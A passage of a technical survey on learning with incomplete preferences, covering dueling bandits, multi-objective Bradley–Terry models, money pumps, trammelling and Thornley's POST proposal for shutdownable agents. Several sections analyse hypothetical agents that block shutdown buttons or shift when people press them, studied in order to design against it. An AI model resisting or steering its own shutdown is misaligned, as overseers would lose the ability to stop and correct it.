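The tolerance of 0.005 is half the distance between 0.51 and 0.50, so the learner can tell which of the two is the true win rate. To distinguish 0.501 from 0.50, the learner would need about 7.4 million comparisons.

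This calculation assumes that the learner knows which margin to look for. If it doesn't, forced answers can confirm that a pair is ranked, but no number of them can establish that the pair is incomparable. In 74,000 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.002, so a win rate of 0.5001 would produce almost the same results. More comparisons would eventually reveal that margin, but they couldn't rule out a smaller one.

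Letting people declare a tie does not help if the learner discards that answer. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe methods that give each option half a point for a tie, which on average is the same as picking the winner by a coin toss.

### Dueling bandits on a partial order

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms in each round and sees only which one wins. *Decoy Bandits Dueling on a Poset* (Audiffren and Ralaivola, 2016) extends this problem to partial orders. It assumes that the better arm of a ranked pair wins more than half the time, and that two incomparable arms each win exactly half. Two arms are ε-indistinguishable if their win rates are within ε of 1/2. A learner can compare two arms repeatedly until it is confident either that one wins more often or that they are ε-indistinguishable.

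Except with a small probability δ, this test reports no false rankings, but it can miss any ranking with a margin below ε. A learner that relies on it returns every undominated arm, possibly along with some dominated arms that lose only narrowly. The learner could recover the exact Pareto set by setting ε below the smallest margin by which an undominated arm beats another arm, but it seldom knows that margin.

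Audiffren and Ralaivola get around the problem with decoys. A decoy of an arm is a worse version of it, which must meet three conditions:

- The arm beats its decoy by a margin of at least Δ.
- Any arm that is better than the original also beats the decoy by at least Δ.
- Any arm that is incomparable with the original is incomparable with the decoy too.

To compare arms a and b, the learner compares a with b's decoy and b with a's decoy. If a is better than b, however slightly, it beats b's decoy by at least Δ. If a and b are incomparable, both comparisons split evenly. This is the small-improvement argument in reverse, since slightly worsening one option breaks a near tie but leaves incomparable options incomparable. Because the learner only has to detect a margin of Δ, it needs at most 4 ln(4/δ)/Δ² comparisons, however close a and b are. With Δ = 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05),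 this is about 1,750.

Decoy comparisons cost the same for terrible arms as for good ones, so the full algorithm, UnchainedBandits, first peels away the arms that are easy to reject:

1. Start with all the arms and a large ε.
2. Put one arm, chosen at random, on a shortlist. Compare each remaining arm directly with everything on the shortlist, remove any arm it beats, and add it if nothing on the list beats it.
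3. Keep only the shortlist, reduce ε and repeat step 2, reusing earlier results.
4. After a set number of passes, make one last pass with decoys in place of direct comparisons, and return the arms that survive.

With probability at least 1 − δ the algorithm returns the exact Pareto set, after a number of comparisons of order

K·W·log(NK²/δ) / Δ²,

where K is the number of arms, N the number of passes and W the width, which is the size of the largest group of arms that are all incomparable with one another. In the running example W is 3. Valid decoys therefore let the learner control both kinds of error.

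The difficulty is making a valid decoy. For a film, Audiffren and Ralaivola suggest lowering the resolution, but they warn that a film shown at 32 by 24 pixels is worse than every other film, whatever its genre. In the running example, a decoy of C = (0.4, 0.4) works only if it is worse than C by less than 0.4 on each objective. Otherwise, A = (1, 0) dominates the decoy, and the learner wrongly concludes that A is better than C. A large Δ reduces the number of comparisons needed but makes the learner more likely to rank options that are not comparable.

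Audiffren and Ralaivola also define regret for this problem. Each comparison adds to the regret the margins by which its two arms fall short of the Pareto set. A learner that compares A with B forever has no regret under this definition but never finds out that C is undominated. The guarantee about comparability comes from the requirement to return the whole Pareto set, as it did for identification under an ordering cone.

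Audiffren and Ralaivola also ran the algorithm, without decoys, on ratings of 159 popular films. For each comparison, a random user who had rated both films decided the winner. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm returned five films, three of which were also among the five with the highest average ratings. The other two were *Fight Club* and a *Star Wars* film, in place of *The Godfather: Part II* and *The Usual Suspects*, which they take as a sign that the algorithm finds the best of each genre. But an even split between users does not show that anyone finds two films incomparable, since half of the users may firmly prefer one film and half the other.

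The problem is much easier if the learner can find out directly whether two arms are comparable. Audiffren and Ralaivola propose SlicingBandits for this setting. It collects arms that are all comparable with one another, finds the best of them with an ordinary dueling bandit method, removes every arm comparable with that winner, and repeats. The running example has six pairs, so six labels are enough to show that only C and D need repeated comparison. In general, labeling takes at most K² queries, and under standard assumptions about win rates the number of remaining comparisons is of order K·log(K²/δ)/m², where m is the smallest margin between an undominated arm and an arm it beats. This controls both kinds of error as long as the labels are never wrong.

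### Why forced answers mislead

The assumption that choices between incomparable options split evenly is doubtful even for a single person. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon suppose instead that someone who must choose between incomparable options weighs the objectives, but with slightly different weights each time.

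Suppose a person's weight on the first objective averages 0.6 and varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. They choose A over B = (0, 1) whenever the weight is above 0.5, which happens about 84 per cent of the time, and A over C whenever it is above 0.4, about 98 per cent of the time. Their choices between B and C split evenly. All three pairs are incomparable, but only the choices between B and C suggest this. A learner that treats the answers as noisy reports of a single utility can fit them perfectly by giving A a value of 0.6 and B and C a value of 0.4 each, with more noise for A against B than for the other two pairs. This fit ranks A above B and C, even though A is incomparable to both. UnchainedBandits would make the same mistake during peeling and discard B and C, because its guarantee depends on incomparable pairs splitting evenly.

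The person in this example is rational in that they always choose an option that dominates the other, so C always beats D = (0.2, 0.2). But they look error-prone to the learner, and Benavoli and colleagues show that this can affect whether a machine defers to them. In their game, a machine that serves the person's preferences can act, do nothing or defer. If the machine is certain of the person's utility, it never defers to someone who makes errors, because they sometimes pick the worse option and choosing for them has a higher expected utility. A machine that models its own uncertainty may still defer, because the person has information that it lacks.

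If the machine allows for several utilities and for incomparable options, deferring to a rational person is never dominated. This does not prove that the machine will defer, because acting without asking may also be undominated.

### Four possible answers

In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person compare two trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that a policy produces. The person can answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. Designers commonly discard pairs that people can't rank, but Drago and colleagues treat "incomparable" as evidence that the objectives conflict. They cite experiments in which people chose more consistently when allowed to defer a decision.

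People may also give this answer because the question is unclear or they can't detect a small difference. Drago and colleagues set these cases aside, but a learner that receives such answers may miss real rankings.

Their model gives the person one utility function per objective and lets the chance of each answer depend only on the differences in utility between the two options. They require the most likely answer to be:

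- "first better" when the first option is far ahead on every objective, and "second better" when it is far behind on every objective;
- "equally good" when the options do not differ on any objective;
- "incomparable" when the first option is far ahead on some objectives and equally far behind on the rest.

A learner fits such a model by minimizing a loss, which for each answer is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. If the loss is convex, any local minimum is also a global minimum. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can both meet the requirements and have a loss that is convex in the utility differences.

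The proof moves the difference along a straight line from (−x, x) through (0, 0) to (x, −x), with x very large. "Incomparable" is the most likely of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss stays bounded. A convex function that stays bounded in both directions along a line must be constant, so "incomparable" has the same probability p all along it. At the midpoint "equally good" is more likely than "incomparable", so p is below 1/2. At the ends "equally good" must be less likely than p, and because its loss is convex, its probability can fall this way only if it goes to zero. The two strict answers then share the remaining 1 − p at each end. Neither may reach p, so each has a probability above 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses therefore also stay bounded, and their probabilities are constant too. The probability of "equally good" must then also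 be constant, and since it is zero at the ends, it is zero everywhere. This contradicts the requirement that "equally good" be the most likely answer at the midpoint.

Drago and colleagues therefore accept a non-convex loss and propose the multi-objective Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score:

- first better: S/2
- second better: −S/2
- equally good: α
- incomparable: γV + β

S is the sum of the utility differences across all objectives. V measures how unequal those differences are, and is the square root of the sum of their squared distances from their mean. The parameters α and β set how readily the person gives the last two answers, and γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict. The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. With one objective and only the two strict answers, this is the Bradley–Terry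 model, the standard model for comparisons.

The table applies the formula to the running example with α = 0.5, β = 0, γ = 0.5 and every reward multiplied by 10.

| Pair | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% | over 99% |
| A and C | 7% | 1% | 4% | 88% |
| C and D | 73% | 1% | 16% | 10% |
| A, raised to (10.1, 0), and A | 22% | 20% | 35% | 22% |

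The last row is a near tie. If people had to pick one of the two options, their answers would split almost evenly here and could do the same for A and B. When they can choose among four answers, the responses for the two pairs look quite different.

The formula's weakness is that V measures how much the differences vary in size but ignores whether they differ in sign. If one option is ahead on one objective and level on the others, V is large even though that option dominates. If γ is too high, the model then rates "incomparable" as more likely than "better" and misses a ranking. If γ is too low and there are at least three objectives, the model rates a strict answer as more likely for some conflicting pairs, which produces a false ranking. For three objectives, values of γ between about 0.31 and 0.61 avoid both problems. For four, γ would have to be both above and below 0.577, so no value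 works, and none works for more than four.

The designer also has to specify the number of objectives. Drago, Mussi and Metelli show in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* that the smallest number equals the order dimension, which is the fewest completions whose shared rankings are exactly the partial order. Finding a set of utilities with this few objectives is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case, and even finding a good approximation is intractable in general. The width is easier to compute, and using that many objectives is always sufficient. In the running example the width is three, although two objectives are enough.

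### What accurate predictions leave open

Drago and colleagues bound how far the learned probabilities of the four answers are from the person's true ones. They measure this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the pairs that the learner asks about. They assume that each utility is a weighted sum of k known features of the trajectory. If the learner stops at any local minimum of the loss after N answers, the divergence is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

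γRΛ · (d^{3/2}·k·√(log(1/δ)/N) + √(dk)·q),

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of objectives, R and Λ limit the size of the parameters and of the feature differences, and q is the share of questions to which the person answers "incomparable".

The first term shrinks as answers accumulate, but the second does not. Only "incomparable" answers make the loss non-convex, so they weaken the guarantee even though they carry the most information about gaps. With two objectives, the learner can avoid the second term by splitting the problem into finitely many convex problems and keeping the best solution. Whether an efficient method exists for three objectives is an open question.

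This bound is an average over questions, so it does not control either kind of error on a particular pair. Suppose one question in a thousand is about A and B, and the person answers "incomparable" 99 per cent of the time, while the learned model gives that answer a probability of 10 per cent. The mistake adds only about 0.002 to the divergence. A designer who cares about a rare comparison, such as one involving shutdown, would have to ask about it often or check it separately.

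Even a learner that predicts every answer perfectly may recover the wrong partial order, because different reward vectors can produce the same answers. With two objectives, shrinking the gap between the two entries of every reward vector can be offset by raising γ. Drago and colleagues fix γ in advance at or above its true value, which can cause this shrinkage. If the true value in the running example is 0.5 and the designer fixes it at 2.5, the learner may recover A as (6, 4), B as (4, 6) and C as (4, 4). A now dominates C, although the model still predicts "incomparable" for the pair 88 per cent of the time. An agent that plans with these rewards therefore ranks A above C when the true order does not. Keeping γ below about 0.707 prevents this with two objectives, because dominance in the learned rewards then always makes "better" a more likely answer than "incomparable".

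The ambiguity is worse with three or more objectives. Rotating all the reward vectors around the diagonal, the line on which all entries are equal, changes neither S nor V, so the probabilities of all four answers stay the same. One such rotation turns a difference of (3, 0, 0), which means that one option dominates the other, into (2, 2, −1), which means that they are incomparable. The learner cannot distinguish these cases with any amount of data, so it may rank incomparable options or treat comparable ones as incomparable.

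Some guarantees about policies still hold, at least when the learned rewards reproduce the person's answers exactly. The sum of the objectives is the same in the true and learned rewards, so the same policies are best under equal weights. With two objectives, any policy that maximizes a positively weighted sum of the learned rewards is undominated under the true ones. With three, another policy may beat such a policy on every objective, but not by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective. With more than three, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal.

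These results limit waste, much as Pareto regret does, but they do not ensure that the learner finds every undominated policy. In the example where the designer set γ five times too high, trying every possible weight on the learned rewards covers only true weights between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent could also meet the guarantee by always maximizing the sum of the objectives, which gives a complete ranking.

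### Giving shutdown priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose building the ranking that matters most for shutdown into the machine instead of learning it. In their model, each act has two parts: whether the machine shuts down and what it does about its task. The machine should never block a shutdown the person has ordered or cause one the person has not ordered, and preferences about one part should not depend on the other.

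Independent preferences of this kind make the utility a sum of one term for shutdown and one for the task. For the machine to obey both commands, the shutdown term has to depend on the command and include a bonus for obedience. A finite bonus can fail when gains from several tasks add up. If the bonus is 10 and disobeying gains 1 per task, the machine does better by disobeying once there are more than ten tasks. An infinite bonus would make differences between tasks irrelevant and the machine useless.

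The proposed solution is lexical priority, in which the machine first compares acts by whether they obey the command and considers the task only to break ties. No number of tasks can then outweigh the command. Learning this rule from comparisons would be risky, because if the data do not record which command the person had given, the machine learns to favour shutting down or staying on, whichever people preferred more often.

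Lexical priority adds a strict preference to ensure that the machine ranks obedience above disobedience, whereas designers of shutdown-neutral agents try to remove the preference between shorter and longer runs. Benavoli and colleagues note that lexical priority still allows the person's task preferences to be incomplete.

The proof takes the command as given, so it does not cover what the machine would do if it could influence the command. Obeying an order to shut down and obeying an order to continue tie on the first comparison, so the machine chooses between them based on its task. If it can do more of its task while running, it would have a reason to stop the person from ordering a shutdown.

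Strict priority also works badly under uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a machine that puts "do not kill" above everything else and so never drives, because driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They argue that shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for its effects, for instance by having a pilot ready to take over from an autopilot. But if almost any action slightly changes the chance that a later shutdown will work, a machine that maximizes this chance first would give up any amount of task reward to increase it slightly.

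## Unresolved comparisons over a sequence of choices

Even an agent that knows its partial order exactly can end up with something worse than what it had at the start when one choice determines what it can choose next. This can happen if it accepts several swaps in a row, each between incomparable options.

### Losing by permissible steps

Suppose an agent holds A = (1, 0.1) and can swap A for B = (0, 1), then B for A⁻ = (0.9, 0). The partial order permits both swaps because B is incomparable to both A and A⁻. An agent that makes both swaps loses 0.1 on each objective.

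Whether this loss counts as regret depends on the benchmark. Each swap has a Pareto gap of zero if we compare it only with the alternative available at that moment, but the final result has a gap of 0.1 if we compare it with everything the agent could have had.

A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic who prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant one, and the full one to the associate one. A dean who charges $20 for each change of contract can lead the academic through three changes and back to the original contract, $60 poorer.

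Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls a money pump "forcing" if the agent's preferences compel it to accept the loss, as the academic's do. The swaps from A to A⁻ are a non-forcing pump, because the agent could refuse either one without acting against any preference. A transitive partial order rules out forcing pumps, because if every swap leads to something strictly better, the last option must be strictly better than the first. This protects even an agent that never looks beyond the present choice, so only non-forcing pumps threaten an agent with incomparable options.

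John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, argue that an agent with incomplete preferences follows dominated strategies unless it fills in the missing rankings. Wentworth pictures the agent as a committee in which each member has its own utility function and can veto any change it considers worse.

Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers the committee receives. After heads, it can gain 1 on the first objective by giving up 0.1 on the second. After tails, it can gain 1 on the second by giving up 0.1 on the first. One member vetoes the offer in each case, so nothing changes. If both members agreed before the toss to accept either offer, they would gain 0.45 on each objective on average. A committee that agrees to this then acts as if it ranked outcomes by a weighted sum of the two objectives, with a weight on the first between about 0.09 and 0.91. A single agent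 with the same incomplete preferences would have the same reason to commit in advance.

### Choosing among plans

An agent can avoid the loss from A to A⁻ without ranking B against either of them. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes a policy of never choosing anything strictly worse than an option the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up A for B keeps B when offered A⁻. Keeping B doesn't go against its preferences, because it does not prefer A⁻ to B.

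Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies a similar idea to whole plans, where a plan specifies what the agent will choose at every later point, whatever happens by chance. At each point the agent does the following:

1. List the plans that are still available.
2. Discard every plan that is strictly worse than another on the list. Then discard any plan that the agent ranks as equal to a discarded one, and repeat until nothing changes.
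3. From the plans that remain, discard any that was unacceptable at an earlier point if another remaining plan was acceptable then.
4. Follow any plan that is left.

Step 2 comes from Bradley (2015), *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. With transitive preferences, the part about equal plans makes no difference, because anything that beats a plan also beats its equals. Bradley shows that a weaker condition, Suzumura consistency, is necessary and sufficient for the rule always to leave at least one plan to choose. This condition forbids only cycles of "at least as good as" that contain a strict preference.

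In the example, the agent starts with three plans, which end in A, B and A⁻. It discards the one ending in A⁻, because A is better, and may follow either of the others. If it swaps A for B, the plans still available end in B and A⁻, and neither is worse than the other. But the agent keeps B, because it discarded the plan ending in A⁻ at the start.

Petersen proves that when an agent knows all the choices it will face, a plan is acceptable at the start if and only if what is left of it remains acceptable later. The agent can therefore reach every undominated outcome and no dominated one. The proof assumes only that the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent.

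Under uncertainty, the agent compares the expected values of plans under every utility function that fits its preferences. The corresponding proof needs three further assumptions:

- The value of a plan is the average of the values of its possible continuations, weighted by their probabilities.
- The agent's preferences between plans do not change along the way.
- The probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

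The last assumption fails if, for example, somebody predicts the agent's plans and acts on the prediction. Petersen's proof for agents that use backward induction (working out their last choices first) does not need this assumption. Bradley's rule alone can lead these agents to a dominated outcome, but Dynamic Strong Maximality does not.

Under uncertainty, the agent is guaranteed to avoid the loss only if it keeps the plan it chose before the coin toss. The rule excludes the plan of refusing both offers, because accepting both is better. But it permits refusing after heads and accepting after tails, and it also permits the reverse. Refusing is therefore acceptable once the coin has landed, whichever side comes up. An agent that chooses a new plan after seeing the coin might refuse in either case, which is the dominated strategy. Petersen's proof does not rule this out, because it holds fixed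 the planned choice for the outcome that did not occur.

Decision theorists call this resolute choice, and not all of them think it is rational. Gustafsson argues that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this view, an agent that holds B may take A⁻ even if it once held A. Thornley replies, in the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, that designers of artificial agents need to know what their agents will do, not what rationality requires. This seems right for a designer who can train an agent to keep to its plans, though the training might fail.

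*Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (Kulkarni, Fu and Topcu, 2025) gives a related guarantee for agents that face an opponent. It constructs strategies for two-player stochastic games in which the players have opposite and possibly incomplete preferences. These strategies secure an undominated outcome despite the opponent's moves, and the paper illustrates them with drone deliveries. As with Petersen's rule, avoiding dominated outcomes does not determine which undominated outcome the agent chooses.

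### Trammelling

An agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality can look as if it has filled in its missing rankings. After swapping A for B, it always refuses to swap B for A⁻, although it has no preference between them. Petersen coined the term trammelling for the worry that, over many choices, such an agent will come to act as if it had a complete ranking.

Petersen and Eric Chen argue that this does not happen if the agent can foresee its choices, or at least assign probabilities to them. They use Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, the choices they require and the choices the agent makes. The agent originally chose among A, B and A⁻. Its preferences permitted both A and B, and its later refusal of A⁻ merely carries out that original decision.

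"Regret Guarantees for Agents with Only a Partial Order over Outcomes" compares the agent to a mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But the mule could equally well have started towards the water, so the prediction does not show that it prefers hay.

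This argument is conceptual, as Petersen acknowledges, and it does not cover options the agent never considered. Suppose the agent believes it is choosing only between A and B. It picks B and then receives an unexpected offer of A⁻. Under an extended version of the rule, the agent considers the old and new options together and rejects A⁻ because it could have had A. It then reliably chooses B over A⁻, even though it cannot compare the two and never made a decision among all three options. Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

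For such surprises Petersen proves three results, all of which assume that no chance events occur along the way:

- If the new choices lead only to outcomes the agent already knew about, it can still choose as freely among the acceptable ones as before.
- If new outcomes appear and preferences are transitive, the choice stays open among available outcomes that are incomparable with one another, provided that no outcome is strictly better than any of them.
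- If comparability is transitive as well, the outcomes fall into classes. Outcomes in the same class are comparable, and outcomes in different classes are not. The choice then stays open among at least as many outcomes as there are classes, because it includes the best of each class.

The condition on comparability fits shutdown better than reward vectors. If an agent can rank any two runs of the same length but no two runs of different lengths, each length forms a class. Under the Pareto order, adding a single bad option can mean that comparability no longer divides the options into classes. A and B both dominate (0, 0), so each is comparable with it, but they are not comparable with each other. Petersen's second result still applies then, but the third does not.

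Even where there are classes, the third result protects only the best outcome in each. Suppose an agent chooses a short run over a long run worth 10, and is then unexpectedly offered a long run worth 9. The extended rule makes it keep the short run every time. If it had chosen the long run first and then unexpectedly been offered a slightly worse version of the short run, it would have kept the long run every time. In both cases the agent reliably chooses one length over the other, although it has no preference about length.

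### Permitted plans and actual behaviour

Wentworth replied to Petersen that, for shutdown, it matters little which plans were acceptable at first. On his reading, the agent picks one acceptable plan and then behaves as if it had complete preferences favouring that plan. The rule therefore "frontloads all the trammelling" into the first moment. If one acceptable plan ends with people pressing the shutdown button and another ends with the button unpressed, the agent picks one and might then stop anyone from changing the result.

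Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans does not make an agent safe to shut down. It is meant to give the agent no reason to shift probability from one acceptable outcome to another, and Thornley's proposal adds further requirements to prevent resistance. Wentworth then restates the goal in terms of behaviour. The agent should turn down every costly chance to influence whether the button gets pressed, but still spend resources on better results within pressed runs and within unpressed runs. An agent with a complete ranking cannot do this if it faces enough such chances. The main point they leave open is whether an agent that follows Petersen's rule can keep doing it. Petersen had also not yet worked out how the rule combines with Thornley's other requirements.

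In one commenter's example, an agent holds A⁻ and can swap it for B, and then B for A. Keeping A⁻ is worse than ending with A, so Dynamic Strong Maximality requires the agent to make the first swap. If B is a state where the button is pressed, the agent has to bring that state about. Petersen correctly answers that the agent may still end up with either A or B and has no reason to favour one of them, but the rule still requires the agent to interfere with the button.

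In the discussion of *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, Thornley concedes more than Petersen does, granting that agents which avoid money pumps by sticking to a plan act as if they had completed their preferences. He argues that this is harmless if the agent already has a strict preference against resisting shutdown, because trammelling fills gaps in the agent's preferences but does not overturn existing ones. The strict preference comes from Timestep Dominance, the principle that an agent prefers one option to another if the first has at least as high an expected utility for every possible shutdown time, and a higher one for at least one time.

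In Thornley's example, leaving the button alone gives the agent a utility of 1 in the first step and a 10 per cent chance of a second step worth 2. Blocking the button gives nothing in the first step but raises the chance of the second to 90 per cent. An agent that maximized total expected utility would block the button, because blocking it has an expected utility of 1.8 and leaving it alone has 1.2. But leaving it alone is worth more whether the run lasts one step (1 against 0) or two (3 against 2), so an agent that satisfies Timestep Dominance leaves it alone.

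The argument assumes that resisting shutdown always requires the agent to give something up and never improves the results for a given length of run. Thornley calls this a hypothesis and asks for counterexamples. A trade that Wentworth describes seems to provide one. In it, an agent changes when the button gets pressed but not how often. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In the first, a short run is worth 5 and a long run is worth 1, and in the second these values are reversed. If people press the button half the time in each situation, runs of either length are worth 3 on average. An agent that gives up 0.1 to ensure that the button gets pressed only in the first situation raises the average to 4.9 for both lengths. Timestep Dominance then requires the agent to interfere, which leaves the overall chance of shutdown the same but means that people no longer decide when it happens.

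### Three learners with the same regret

The dispute is about the difference between what an agent would accept and what it does. Learning theory covers only part of what the agent does, and none of what it would accept. Regret depends only on the learner's choices, the rewards and the benchmark. A learner that picks A arbitrarily in the first round and then sticks to it makes the same choices as one that ranks A above B, so their regret is the same under every measure. No regret bound in this problem can therefore show that B was also acceptable to the learner.

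The difficulty of distinguishing indifference from incompleteness is older than learning theory. *Constructive Decision Theory* notes that Leonard Savage discussed it in 1954.

Three learners know the rewards of A and B and have no other arms. The first tosses a coin once and commits to the result, the second tosses a coin in every round, and the third alternates. All three have zero Pareto regret, both round by round and on total rewards. If there were a third arm that beat the average of A and B, mixing A and B would lead to regret on total rewards. Regret under a fixed weighting separates some of the learners. If the weight on the first objective is 0.9, committing to A has no regret, while tossing a coin in every round and alternating both lose 0.405 per round on average. But this regret depends only on how often each learner chose A, so it can't show why they chose it.

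A complete ranking could produce each of these patterns, so the table also lists an observation that could expose one.

| Learner | Complete ranking that would produce the same choices | Observation that could expose the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Commits to A after one coin toss | A above B | Start afresh many times and see whether it ever commits to B |
| Randomizes in every round | Even odds above all other odds | See whether it gives up reward to keep the coin fair |
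| Alternates between A and B | Balanced totals above unbalanced ones | Remove B for ten rounds and see whether it makes up the missed turns |

If the learner breaks ties by a fixed rule, such as always taking the first arm on the list, fresh starts alone do not help, and the tester also has to change the order of the arms. Fresh starts can help with the committing algorithm of Guan and Xu. If A is (1, 0) instead of (1, 0.1), A and B have equally large leads on their own objectives, so random noise can decide which one the algorithm settles on.

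The behavior required of each learner depends on what the designer means by leaving A and B unresolved. If the designer wants the learner to have no strict preference, any of the three patterns is acceptable, and the evidence has to come from other menus. Petersen describes such a test in a reply to a commenter. The tester first offers the learner A, A⁻ and B. Suppose that over many fresh starts it sometimes picks A and sometimes B, but never A⁻. A complete ranking with A and B tied above A⁻ fits these choices. The tester then offers A, B and B⁺ = (0.1, 1.1), a slightly better version of B. If A and B were tied, B⁺ would rank above both, and the learner would always choose it. If the learner still sometimes chooses A, then A and B were not tied.

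The commenter objected that some complete ranking can always explain past choices, so designers might as well build an agent that has one. Petersen answers that a ranking fitted to old choices can mispredict new ones, as it does here when B⁺ becomes available. The test is limited, however, because a learner whose complete ranking varies slightly from one start to the next could also pass it. The improvement also has to be small, except for agents that stay neutral about run length, which do not switch however large the improvement is. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that what such agents give up can therefore grow without limit.

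A designer may want the learner to choose randomly and never give up reward to shift the odds. When each round counts as a separate choice, committing and alternating both fail this requirement, and randomizing in every round meets it only if the learner also refuses to give up reward for different odds. If the choice happens once per run, as with run length, a learner that tosses a coin at the start of each run and keeps to the result also chooses randomly. Wentworth's worry is about what this learner does after the toss. To test this, one could let the toss settle on A, announce that somebody may switch the learner to B, and let the learner give up a little reward to prevent the switch.

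None of the three hands the choice to a person. If the designer wants the learner to do that, the tester has to add an option to ask and see whether the learner uses it. The tester should then answer "A" in some runs and "B" in others, because a learner that asks but follows only one of the answers has not handed over the choice.

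## Training agents to stay neutral between incomparable outcomes

Offering an agent new menus can expose a hidden ranking but does not remove it. Elliott Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal is the most developed plan for training an agent without such a ranking. Unlike lexical priority, it works by removing the agent's preferences about when shutdown happens.

POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a complete run of the agent, from start to shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, which lets it do useful work, and no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

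By the small-improvement argument, this requires an incomplete ranking. Thornley points out in an earlier essay, *The Shutdown Problem*, that if an agent with a complete ranking prefers one long run to another, it can't be neutral between the same short run and both of them.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour: an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. This definition merges two of the things a designer might want from an unresolved comparison, the absence of a strict preference and random choice, so an agent that always picks X out of habit counts as preferring X.

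### From single runs to lotteries

An agent that picks at random between short and long runs might also pick at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it. Thornley replies that outside a toy environment, no action guarantees a run of a particular length. Resisting might give a 99 per cent chance of a long run and allowing shutdown a 1 per cent chance, but both lengths are possible either way. A capable agent would know this, because an agent that assigned zero probability to some length could never learn from evidence that it was wrong. The agent therefore chooses between lotteries over lengths, and POST has to be extended to cover them.

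The first step is to show that the agent has preferences only between lotteries that give some probability to exactly the same lengths. Thornley derives this from POST and three further conditions:

- If the agent prefers one lottery to another, it prefers some possible run of the first to some possible run of the second.
- Its preferences never form a cycle.
- If it has any preference between lotteries whose lengths only partly overlap, it has one in the clearest cases, where one lottery gives a better run in nearly all circumstances and a worse run in none.

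The first condition deals with lotteries that have no lengths in common. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) construct a cycle for lotteries whose lengths partly overlap, using six prospects and three equally likely circumstances.

| Prospect | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3, short | $3, short | $3, short |
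| 2 | $2, short | $2, short | $5, long |
| 3 | $1, short | $4, long | $4, long |
| 4 | $3, long | $3, long | $3, long |
| 5 | $5, short | $2, long | $2, long |
| 6 | $4, short | $4, short | $1, long |

Each prospect earns more than the next in two of the three circumstances. In the third, their lengths differ, so the agent cannot compare them. The same holds between prospect 6 and prospect 1. If two circumstances out of three were enough for a preference, the agent would prefer each prospect to the next and prospect 6 to prospect 1, which is a cycle. Adding more circumstances produces a similar cycle for any stricter threshold, so the agent cannot base its preferences on such a threshold.

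The second step is a principle Thornley calls "If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts". Under this principle, an agent with no preference between several lotteries will not give anything up to change their odds. In his example, a shop gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. A customer with no preference between the flavours would not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. Thornley and colleagues prove that an agent that violates the principle follows a dominated policy. In other situations it chooses between the same lotteries at random, so it could have shifted the odds there without giving anything up. The proof assumes that the agent expects both kinds of situation and judges its policy across them together.

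These steps lead to a condition called Neutrality, which is nearly the same as Timestep Dominance. If one lottery is at least as good as another for every possible length and better for at least one, the agent chooses it. This rules out resistance that would leave the agent worse off for at least one length and better off for none. Thornley thinks almost all resistance is like this, because it takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its task.

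Thornley discusses two kinds of exception. An agent might build a factory on top of the shutdown button simply because the site is convenient, which designers can guard against by having several ways to shut the agent down. The other is harder to deal with. Suppose allowing shutdown yields 1 paperclip in a short run and 3 in a long one, while resisting yields 0 and 10. Resisting yields so many in a long run because an agent that has resisted and is still running has evidence of its own power. Each option is better for one length, so Neutrality permits resistance. He replies that surviving after a token effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would prefer a token effort. In his example, that effort raises the chance of a long run by only 0.01 percentage points. His reply may be right, but it depends on how the agent interprets evidence, which POST does not control.

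### Neutrality+

Neutrality also does not settle many ordinary decisions. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now and nothing later, or nothing now and $3 later, with a 1 per cent chance of shutdown in between. The first option is better if the shutdown happens and the second is better if it doesn't, so Neutrality does not favour either.

Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. For two lotteries X and Y with the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

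Σ_l u_l(X_l) > Σ_l u_l(Y_l).

Here X_l is what X yields if the run has length l, and u_l is the agent's utility function for runs of that length. Taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent waits. The probabilities of the lengths do not appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

The derivation adds four conditions to Neutrality:

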